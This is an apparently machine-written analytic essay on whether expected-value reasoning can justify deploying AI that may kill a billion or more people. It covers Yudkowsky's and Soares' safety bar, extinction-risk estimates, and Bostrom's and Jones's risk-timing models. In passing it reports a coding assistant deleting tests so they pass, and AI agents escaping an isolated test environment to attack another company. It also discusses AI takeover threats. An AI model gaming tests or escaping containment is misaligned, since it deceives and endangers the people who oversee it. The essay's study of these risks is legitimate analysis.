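# Can expected-value reasoning justify deploying an AI system that may kill very large numbers of people?

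## The question and the proposal that raised it

Expected-value reasoning is a way of choosing under uncertainty. For each option, the chooser multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then prefers the option with the highest total. Insurers and economists routinely work this way. Some people who write about artificial intelligence have applied the same method to an AI system capable enough to end most disease and poverty, but hard enough to control that it might kill a billion people, or everyone. If the good outcome is valuable enough, deploying the system can have the higher expected value even when the chance of disaster is large. Whether that would justify deploying it is mostly a question for moral philosophy.

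The best-known statement of how much risk might be acceptable comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects advanced AI to kill everyone. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* gives a long list of reasons for that expectation. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match or beat people at almost any intellectual task.) To show how little he is asking for, he writes before the list that he would accept an AGI that can carry out "some pivotal superhuman engineering task" with a chance below fifty percent of "killing more than one billion people".

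Yudkowsky was talking about alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues the aims its makers or humanity would want. A coding assistant that deletes a program's tests when its user wanted the program to pass them is misaligned in a small way. Yudkowsky complained that critics thought he was demanding perfection, such as a mathematical proof of safety or a machine with exactly human values. He wanted only some real chance that anyone would survive, and said a smaller chance of killing fewer people would be "a nice luxury". He thought existing techniques were not on course to deliver even a real chance of survivors.

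The condition about a pivotal task matters as much as the number. Yudkowsky uses "pivotal task" to mean an act that stops everyone else from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is a system that burns all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He says he does not advocate doing this and uses it to indicate roughly how powerful the system would have to be. A system that is harmless because it is weak does not qualify, since building it, like building a sponge (his comparison), would not stop another company from building a dangerous system six months later.

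### From a remark to a definition

On 7 October 2022 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, turned the remark into a definition. Posting under the name So8res (2022), in *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, he called an AGI safe when the odds that its deployment kills over a billion people are no worse than even. Deployment here means putting a system to work in the world, at the point after which a failure may not be reversible. Letting a model solve practice problems on an isolated computer is testing; handing it the controls of a power grid is deployment. (The line is blurrier than it sounds. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, as SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* recounts.)

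Soares kept the condition that the system be useful, meaning that it must be able to end what he calls the acute risk period, the time in which some developer might build an AI that kills everyone. Plenty of existing software is safe in the sense that it will not destroy the world, and he thought the hard part was building a system both safe and relevant. He added a view about trade-offs that is not in Yudkowsky's remark. He wrote that ordinary engineers do not treat safety as infinitely more important than everything else, and he rejected any precautionary principle that rules out risks even when the benefits clearly outweigh them. His stated goal was to use AI to bring about near-optimal outcomes in the long run, and he thought humanity must eventually build superintelligence because so much depends on what becomes of the universe's resources. In the meantime he wanted researchers to do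 less work on making AI more capable, because he expected the present course to end in disaster.

One reader of the post asked whether Soares would really be okay with releasing an AI that had a 25% chance of killing over a billion people and a 50% chance of killing at least hundreds of millions. The reader also asked whether he only meant that anyone who got that far could easily get a lot further. People who replied chose the second reading and pointed to his claim that a team with such a system could readily make it much safer. One commenter doubted that Soares, Yudkowsky or anyone else would be content to release an AI that would kill hundreds of millions.

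That seems a fair account of what Soares expected, but it doesn't quite settle the question. If the team tries to lower the risk and can't, or has no time to try, the system still counts as safe under the definition, and somebody still has to decide whether to turn it on. Yudkowsky's "I'll take it" reads like a yes. Another reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post by So8res, rejected the whole plan of having one AI perform a pivotal act, and described safety as a continuing process with several layers, such as monitoring and robustness. On that view, nobody should let the situation reach the point where this decision has to be made.

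### What the bar amounts to in deaths

Expected value, stated exactly, is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. A coin toss that pays £100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of £50. Deaths work the same way. If a system has exactly a 50% chance of killing a billion people and otherwise kills nobody, its expected deaths are

0.5 × 1 billion = 500 million.

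This is the least that a system exactly at the bar can carry. The most is far higher, because the bar sets no limit on how many people die in the bad half of the possibilities, and leaves room for up to a billion deaths in the other half. About 8.2 billion people are alive. So the worst system that still qualifies has a 50% chance of killing all of them and a 50% chance of killing a billion:

0.5 × 8.2 billion + 0.5 × 1 billion = 4.6 billion.

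For an average person, that is the difference between a 6% chance of dying and a 56% chance.

The bar also gives odd results in intermediate cases. A system certain to kill 900 million people has no chance of killing more than a billion, so on a literal reading it passes. A system with a 51% chance of killing 1.1 billion people, and otherwise killing no one, fails, though its expected deaths (561 million) are lower. Neither man offered the bar as a careful ranking of outcomes. But a system can meet the bar without having a favourable expected value, so anyone defending deployment by expected value has to show that separately.

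Mass fatality means the death of a large part of humanity, from about a billion people up to everyone. A pandemic that killed one person in eight would be a mass fatality. Extinction is the extreme case, in which everyone dies and there are no later generations.

### How likely people in the field think it is

Many of the people building AI say the chance of catastrophe is not negligible, so the question is a practical one. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, a figure he finds absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about half. Both spoke in a series of interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. SMARTmania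 notes that Palisade acknowledges its interviewees are not a representative sample. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, points out that Irving gave no time horizon. Klainerman also cites a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who was assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown.

Company heads tend to be vaguer about what they are estimating. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists estimates of around 20% from Elon Musk and 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The highest estimate it lists is 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and the lowest is from Yann LeCun, who founded AMI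 Labs and considers the event much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. A table in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists Yudkowsky at above 95% and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, at above zero.

Other figures concern loss of control. Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, said in November 2026 that building AI as quickly and easily as possible would mean "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) also quotes his estimate of maybe 20% that within a year misaligned AI leaves people dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage. A takeover need not kill large numbers of people. In a comment on the forum post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put the probability that a takeover would involve billions of deaths nearer 50% than 99%. Taking that probability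 as 50% and multiplying it by his coin flip gives a 25% chance of billions of deaths. The product is only an illustration, because he gave the two figures on separate occasions and the coin flip assumes the most hurried path. A 25% chance would easily meet the bar that Yudkowsky thought nobody was on course to reach.

Most of the numbers above are under 50%. They mostly describe the whole course of AI development, not the deployment of one system that could end the acute danger, so they don't show that any actual system qualifies. But for someone who believes them, the probability requirement is not very demanding, and whether a risk of that size is acceptable becomes a practical question.

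Surveys of the wider field give similar results, though the answers vary widely. In September 2026, the research group AI Impacts published a survey it had conducted in December 2024. Researchers' mean estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 18.3%. The median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, adds that 51% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more, that only about a tenth of the people invited responded, and that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that the lower and upper quartiles are 1% and 25%, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

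*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms people were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of those optimists also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. So a researcher can be hopeful on balance and still think the risk of disaster is large, and the expected-value argument has some appeal to people who hold both views.

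Hardly any of these estimates are for the event specified in the bar, roughly a billion deaths. One exception comes from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chances of various AI-caused disasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that they put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. These figures are far lower than the insiders' estimates, even though the insiders were mostly estimating the chances of worse outcomes.

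Hinton, who gives one of these estimates himself, told CNN that people who make them are "just making a wild guess". Shendruk calls the usual figure "a hunch with a percent sign", since nobody has measured anything, and cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say that forecasters here have no special knowledge behind their hunches. Harford points out that forecasters normally improve by naming a definite event, setting a deadline and waiting to see who was right, but if all humans died, nobody would be around to check. The project he describes partly avoids this problem by also asking about smaller losses.

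These doubts about the precision of the figures seem right, but they don't support going ahead. Someone who cannot tell whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 50% also cannot tell whether deployment has a positive expected value, unless the benefits are large enough to outweigh the expected harm even at 50%.

### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky and Soares did not write out a full expected-value case for deploying a system at the bar. A defender of deployment would need something like this:

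1. The benefits of the system and the deaths it may cause can go on one scale of value.
2. On that scale, the probability-weighted benefits exceed the probability-weighted losses.
3. A favourable sum makes deployment permissible, even though other people bear the risk.
4. No better option is available.

If all four hold, deploying the system is permissible. If any one fails, the argument doesn't go through, though some other argument might.

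Two systems can both sit exactly at the bar and still need very different benefits to break even, because the sum depends on details that the bar leaves open. A rough calculation can illustrate this by counting only people now alive and assuming that every survivor gains the same amount. With 500 million expected deaths, there are 7.7 billion expected survivors, and the sum breaks even when each survivor gains about 6.5% of what a person who dies loses. That is perhaps a modest requirement for a technology that cures most diseases. With 4.6 billion expected deaths, there are only 3.6 billion expected survivors, and each would have to gain about 1.3 times what a person who dies loses.

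Even this much assumes that a gain to one person can cancel a death suffered by another, and a person who rejects that assumption will reject the whole calculation. Someone else may accept the calculation but deny that a good total makes the act permissible, because of who bears the risk. Risk imposition is exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm follows. For example, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody has still imposed a risk on whoever was crossing. A developer that deploys a system at the bar imposes a risk on everyone alive, nearly all of whom have had no say.

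Yudkowsky's own version of the argument depends mostly on the claim that nothing better is available. He would accept a 50% chance of an AI killing a billion people because he thinks the likely alternative is an AI that kills everybody. Someone who thinks humanity could wait twenty years and build something safer might agree with all his numbers and still oppose deployment.

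## Longer lives as the benefit: expected life-years for people now alive

People would also die during a twenty-year wait for a safer system. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age, which adds up to about 1.2 billion over twenty years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from this daily figure and considers how launching a dangerous AI would affect the life expectancy of people now alive. In reply to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since old age will kill nearly all of us within some decades. He compares humanity to a patient considering risky surgery for a fatal illness, because he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could end most disease and reverse ageing.

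Bostrom measures benefits and harms in life-years. A life-year is one year of life for one person, so a drug that gives ten people three more years each adds thirty. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever is chosen, and he leaves future generations for other work. Deaths and benefits can both be counted in life-years, because a death subtracts the years the person would otherwise have had and a cure adds years. Anyone who accepts this unit has more or less accepted the first premise of the argument for deployment, that benefits and deaths can go on one scale, and the remaining question is whether the total favours deployment.

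### Launch now or never

One of the two options in Bostrom's simplest model is never to launch (his word for deploy) superintelligence. The average person alive today would then have about 40 years left. He gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounding.

The other option is to launch immediately. With probability x, everyone dies at once. Otherwise, medicine brings everyone's yearly chance of dying down to that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%, and keeps it there. People would still die in accidents, for example, but at that rate they would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Launching raises life expectancy when

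(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a risk of exactly 97%, each person has a 3% chance of 1,400 more years. That is 42 expected years, slightly better than 40.

The general version uses hazards, which are yearly chances of dying. Call the hazard before launch m0 and the hazard after a successful launch m1, and let q0 and q1 stand for how good a year of life is before and after. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

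x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

The limit falls a long way if the AI doesn't cure ageing. The forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these limits for a gain of 1,360 years and for a gain of only 20:

| Life expectancy after launch | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

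People now alive have about 40 years left on average, so a system with a 50% chance of killing everyone breaks even if success raises that to 80. If success added only 20 years of ordinary life, the system would lower average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 30. A favourable expected value therefore depends mostly on defeating ageing or making life much better.

Bostrom's 97% figure is the chance of extinction at which launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it would give people now alive the same expected years of life. He adds that a misaligned AI might leave some people alive, so on his assumptions the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher, plausibly as high as 100%. But hardly anyone proposes never launching. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, as Bostrom notes, seem to want superintelligence eventually. A more realistic choice is between launching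 now and launching later, when the system might be safer.

### Choosing when to launch

His second model adds time. Until launch, everyone faces a constant hazard m0 = 1/40, or 2.5% a year. After a successful launch the hazard is m1 = 1/1,400. The chance that the launch kills everyone starts at p0 and falls as safety research goes on. If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, the risk after t years is

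p0 × e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g).

The expected remaining life of someone alive today, if launch comes at time t, is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt)) × 1/m1.

The first term is the number of years a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years.

Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer, but some people die before it comes. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

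p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r),

and the best delay is the time the risk takes to fall that far:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

If this comes out at zero or below, the best time is now.

Take a system with a 50% chance of killing everyone today, and suppose that safety research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year. Then r is about 0.0513, and the balance point is

p* = 0.02429/0.07629 = 32%.

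The risk of extinction takes 8.8 years to fall from 50% to 32%. Launching at that point gives the average person now alive about 774 expected years, compared with 700 for launching immediately and 40 for never launching. In this model, a person has a 20% chance of dying of ordinary causes before the launch, a 26% chance of dying because of the launch and a 55% chance of the long life (the figures are rounded). Waiting 50 years would bring the risk below 4%, but expected life would drop to about 414 years because most people now alive would die before the launch.

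The delay that maximises life expectancy ends with a launch that has nearly a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. The developer accepts that risk because making the system safer takes too long, and the slower the research, the higher the acceptable risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is 9.4 years and the launch carries a 19% risk. If it removes 50% a year, the best delay is 3.9 years and the risk is about 3%. If it removes only 1% a year, the best policy is to launch immediately at 50% risk. The best delay is therefore longest at intermediate rates of progress and shorter when progress is very fast or very slow.

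With no safety progress at all, the formula reduces to the launch-or-never limit of 97%, and immediate launch is best even at a 95% risk. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to this result in particular, although he counts Bostrom among the people who have most influenced his thinking about AI. He calls it paternalism to give people radical life extension at the price of a 95% chance that everyone is killed. (Not every extreme case comes out that way. With an initial risk of 95% falling by 1% a year, the formula gives a wait of about 31 years. The paper's table has 14.3 there, the same as for an 80% risk, which looks like a misprint.)

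In this model, repeating the calculation each year doesn't postpone the launch forever, because the risk falls during the wait. The best delay is 8.8 years today. After one year, the risk is 47.5% and the best remaining delay is 7.8 years. After 8.8 years, the risk is 32% and the best remaining delay is zero. The model gives everyone the same yearly chance of dying at any age, so the survivors still have 40 years ahead of them on average, and only the fall in risk changes the best delay.

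People could still delay a launch for other reasons. Bostrom mentions that they might keep deciding "not today", like swimmers who won't get into cold water, or that successive decision-makers might each be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting.

### Impatience, better lives and the value of extra years

Bostrom then relaxes several assumptions in turn. The table below applies his formula for each version to the same case, a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

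| Version | Highest risk worth taking, if the choice is launch or never | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 97% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 15.3 years | 23% |
| Life after launch twice as good | 72% | 5.7 years | 37% |
| Extra years worth less and less (curvature 0.26) | 61% | about 9 years | 31% |

Discounting means counting a year of life for less the later it comes. At 3% a year, a year lived a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year lived now. The 1,400 years people could gain shrink to the equivalent of about 33 present years, while the ordinary 40 they could lose shrink to 18. The gain falls from 35 times the loss to less than twice the loss, and the launch-or-never limit falls from 97% to 44%. This discount reflects only impatience, since the model already includes the chance of dying before the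 later years arrive. Whether people ought to be impatient about their own lives is debatable, but many are, and the 97% limit is too high for them.

A better life after launch, by contrast, raises the break-even risk, though the effect levels off. Even if that life were infinitely good, the break-even risk in this case would be only about 52%. Someone facing a higher risk would do better to wait, because living to see the new era would matter most. A large enough gap in quality can also reverse the effect of discounting, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the better life too.

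The last row deals with how much extra years are worth to the person who gets them. The basic model treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as valuable as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way, and remarks that few would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. He therefore uses a curve on which each additional year adds less than the one before. If a life contains x (discounted, quality-adjusted) years, its value is

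x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

where γ measures the curvature. At γ = 0 every year counts the same, and a higher γ gives more caution. He takes 0.26 as his middle value, from studies in health economics that fit such curves to how people value length of life, and also tries 0.15 and 0.35. The results shift only moderately. If the 50% risk falls by 10% a year, for example, the best delay runs from 7.7 years at the lowest curvature to 9.0 at the highest.

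That is fairly mild caution. A person with a curvature of 0.26 refuses Bostrom's coin flip, but accepts it once heads multiplies their remaining life by slightly more than two and a half. Someone with 40 years left would accept an even chance of dying today to get 103 years instead. Some people would take that bet, but I suspect most wouldn't. The health-economics studies presumably dealt with ordinary lifespans, so using their curve to value the ninth century of someone's life is a long extrapolation. The answer also depends on the form of the curve. At a curvature of 1 or more, this formula makes immediate death infinitely bad, so no prize justifies any risk of it.

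The curved version is also more open to the objection that it leads to endless postponement. Because the first years count most, a person always has a reason to live a few more before taking the risk. If the risk is 50% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the best delay is 1.9 years. If someone waits that long and then recalculates, counting only the years still to come, the risk is 49.9% and the best delay is still about 1.9 years. Sticking to the original plan avoids this repeated delay, but it means counting years people have already lived when deciding what to do next.

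Haggstrom thinks this exercise misdescribes what people want. He expects that the average person would not accept a 95%, 20%, or even 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, and that most would find the question absurd. This is a guess with no survey behind it, and people who find a question absurd have not necessarily thought about it. But Bostrom's curve doesn't settle what people want either, since no one has shown that it fits choices on this scale.

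A stronger view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", holds that dying before about seventy is bad, but that living much longer does not make someone significantly better off, because they have already had a full life. If so, most of the 1,400 years are worth very little, while an early launch might deprive young people of the seventy years that matter. Bostrom accepts that the best delay would then be significantly longer.

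He rejects the view because he thinks it confuses old age with the things that usually come with it, such as illness, loneliness and dependence on others. Rejuvenation would remove many of those. He also cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people deciding on their behalf underestimated this reluctance. Those patients had not had enough of life at eighty, which counts against drawing a line at seventy. But the study doesn't show that their five-hundredth year would be worth about as much to them as their fiftieth, which the basic model requires.

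### Pausing once the system exists

The models so far assume that superintelligence is available today and that safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom's next version divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, nobody has a full AGI, so researchers study weaker systems and guess what will carry over. In the second, the system exists but has not been launched. He expects a "safety windfall" at the start of this phase, because researchers can test the actual system in confinement and use its abilities in their own work. They solve the easiest problems first, and progress then slows.

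In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. If AGI were available now with a 50% risk, and the 5% rate applied in the five-year period, the best pause would be 1.3 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 26%. If AGI were ten years away, researchers would have made it safer by the time it arrived, but the best pause would still be 1.3 years.

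A decision-maker who can also speed up the first phase will often want to reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching it, advice Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI would by default arrive in twenty years, with the risk starting at 50% and falling by 5% a year until then. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, it would be best to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch. At the paper's rates, that means launching next year at 26% risk instead of in twenty-one years at about 10% risk.

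This result depends on the windfall being equally large no matter how little preparation precedes it, which seems doubtful to me. Researchers who had spent twenty years on weaker systems would surely learn more in their first months with a real one than researchers who had spent none. If so, skipping the first phase reduces safety more than the model implies.

The most elaborate version adds safety tests. The developer doesn't know how dangerous the system is, so it starts by giving equal weight to seven possible risks from 1% to 99%. The developer tests the system each time research cuts the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone therefore passes four times out of five. These tests are good at identifying very dangerous systems but poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.

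With tests, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than to launch on a fixed date. In one scenario this raises the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.05 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another the wait drops from 6.3 years to 4.23 and the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%, because good results make an earlier launch worthwhile. Testing raises expected value by less than 4% in every scenario, which Bostrom attributes partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive. He adds that testing is much less valuable if decision-makers are unwilling to act on a bad result.

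### How far the inputs can be trusted

In the timing model, the best delay depends little on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years, though that figure looks like the weakest input. The best delay in the worked case is 8.8 years. It would be 8.2 years if people lived forever after a successful launch, and 12.6 if they lived 200 years. The delay becomes much longer only when the gain in life expectancy is small. If life expectancy after launch were 60 years, the best delay would be nearly 30 years and the risk at launch would be 11%.

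The yearly chance of dying before launch matters more, and the model sets it too high. At the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom starts from, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of the world's population. In the model, 2.5% die each year, which would be about 205 million people. Bostrom gets this rate by assuming an average of 40 remaining years and a constant risk of death, whereas the actual risk rises with age. This makes the next decade of waiting look more than three times as deadly as it is.

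Replacing 2.5% with 0.76% lowers the balance point in the worked case from 32% to about 12%, and the risk would take 28 years to fall that far. But 0.76% is too low, because the death rate of the people now alive will rise as they age. The right answer lies between the two results, with a longer wait and a safer launch than the published formula gives.

Rejuvenation is also certain in these models as long as the AI doesn't kill everyone. Suppose instead that a survivable launch leads to rejuvenation only 10% of the time, and otherwise leaves people with their ordinary 40 years. The launch-or-never limit then falls from 97% to 77%. Even a 1% chance of rejuvenation would justify a 25% risk of killing everyone, which suggests that the high limits come mostly from treating every year as equally valuable. With discounting at 3% a year, a 10% chance of rejuvenation would justify a risk of only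 about 7%, and a 1% chance would justify a risk of under 1%. So someone who both discounts future years and doubts the medicine would accept far less risk than someone who does only one of these.

The model also cuts everyone's death rate on the day of launch, which assumes that new treatments take no time to test or distribute. When Bostrom discusses AI systems that fall just short of AGI, he points out that treatments have to go through clinical trials and then take time to reach the whole world. Superintelligence might shorten both steps, but if rejuvenation still took ten years to reach people, about a fifth of them would die waiting, at the model's pre-launch death rate.

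If ordinary medical research, or AI tools much weaker than AGI, could slow ageing, people could live longer without superintelligence and so wait longer for a safer launch. Halving the death rate in the worked case lengthens the best delay from 8.8 years to 19.4 and lowers the risk at launch from 32% to 18%. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years' time, since most people now alive could expect to be alive then. Even before a treatment existed, a reliable prospect of one would raise life expectancy without AI.

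He also tests an extreme case in which the death rate drops to the 1/1,400 level as soon as AGI becomes available, so that a launch would add no further years. With discounting at 3% a year, the best pause for a system that starts at 50% risk grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 in the first of his scenarios. With discounting at 1.5%, it is 14.9 years. The pause stays finite because he still assumes that life after launch is twice as good and that people are impatient for it. If the death rate doubled instead, the best pause would stay at 1.3 years.

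The paper doesn't estimate how likely such medical progress is. Bostrom says only that it is more plausible if AGI is several decades away, and his main results assume that it doesn't happen. For someone aged thirty, this probability could be the most important number in the calculation. It matters less for someone aged eighty, who will probably not live long enough to benefit from slow improvements in medicine. Cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would have a similar effect to medical progress if it worked, because people who died before the launch could still benefit from it.

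### What Bostrom takes the result to show

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". He points out that nobody controls the launch date and that attempts to impose a pause could backfire. Haggstrom calls the restriction to people now alive "a kind of deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom answer charges of recklessness by saying he was merely working out what one moral view implies. Haggstrom also holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the one that includes future generations for later work that may never appear.

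In comments under the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or claim to endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible, complicated view, and is worth examining separately for that reason. This is a normal way to do philosophy, but it means the paper can't establish the argument's later premises, about whether a favourable sum makes deployment permissible and whether a better option is available.

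Bostrom's wording is less guarded in the paper than in his replies. He writes in the abstract that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting". In one copy he writes that it "becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, but in the forum copy he writes that this "becomes plausible". One commenter predicted that people would quote the paper loosely to support going faster, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

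## Higher living standards as the benefit: the economists' models

Bostrom's models count years of life, and prosperity enters them only by making those years better. Economists have mostly started with prosperity. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for much faster economic growth. The answer depends heavily on how much extra money benefits people who already have plenty.

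### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's first model, society can run a powerful AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption of goods and services at a rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption per person has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Society then switches the AI off, and if humanity has survived, people keep the living standard they have reached, with no further growth or risk. Jones simplifies by assuming that all the growth and danger arrive at once, so society chooses only T.

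Running the AI for one more year makes every later year richer by g, but it carries a chance δ of losing all those years. To compare the two, Jones needs to know how much consumption a year of life is worth. He calls this v and measures it in years of consumption, so v = 6 means that a year of life is worth as much as six years of a person's ordinary consumption. One more year of AI is worthwhile as long as

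δ × v < g,

and society should stop once v has risen to g/δ. The size of the population and the rate at which people discount the future both drop out, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

The current US figure of about 6 is based on the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, scaled up to one death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. US government agencies use similar values to evaluate safety policies. Jones divides the $10 million by the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left, which gives $250,000 a year, and then divides that by average annual consumption of about $40,000.

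Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the long-run American rate. If the risk is 1% a year, another year of use brings a gain worth 10% of a year's consumption and an expected loss of life equivalent to 6%, so society should go ahead. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12% and society should never switch the AI on. The dividing line is a risk of about 1.7% a year. Jones says he made up the 1% and the 2% as illustrations, and he thinks both fall within our uncertainty about the real figure.

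### How quickly extra money stops helping

As the AI runs and people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them. How fast this happens depends on the curvature of utility, where utility is how good a year is for the person living it. Jones uses the same family of curves that Bostrom applies to length of life, but over consumption:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1.

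Death counts as zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. A higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. The value of a year of life is then

v(c) = u(c)/(c × u′(c)),

which is the utility of a year divided by the utility of a proportional rise in consumption. Jones sets ū so that v equals 6 at today's average American consumption, which he takes as 1.

With a risk of 1% a year and growth of 10%, society should stop once v rises from 6 to 10. Under logarithmic utility (γ = 1), v is 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's level. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. With γ = 2, v is 7c − 1, and it reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%.

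| Curvature γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

A planner with logarithmic utility therefore accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity to make people 55 times richer if humanity survives. For comparison, American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

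Logarithmic utility gives even stranger results when the AI is safer. If the yearly risk were 0.5% instead of 1%, society would, under the same rule, run the AI for 140 years, at a total extinction risk of 50%, until people were more than a million times richer. With a curvature of 2, halving the yearly risk raises the total only from 4.4% to 5.3%. Going from a thousand times today's living standards to a million times hardly seems worth a large part of that 50% risk. This seems a good reason to distrust the logarithmic curve on this scale, whatever its merits for ordinary changes in income.

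### Why infinite wealth would buy so little

At a curvature of 2, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however much people consume. Making everyone infinitely rich overnight would therefore improve life by a sixth. Risking a life worth 6 to get one worth 7 makes sense only if the chance of dying is below one in seven, or about 14%.

Even 14% is too high, because people would also get richer without AI. Jones's second model allows for this. Society now decides once whether to adopt the AI, and if the AI kills everyone, it does so immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, which Jones calls a singularity. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200. The table gives the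 highest risk of extinction worth taking in each case.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At a curvature of 1 or below, utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and points out that much of economics assumes a curvature above 1. At a curvature of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth alone justifies a risk of only between 2% and 7%.

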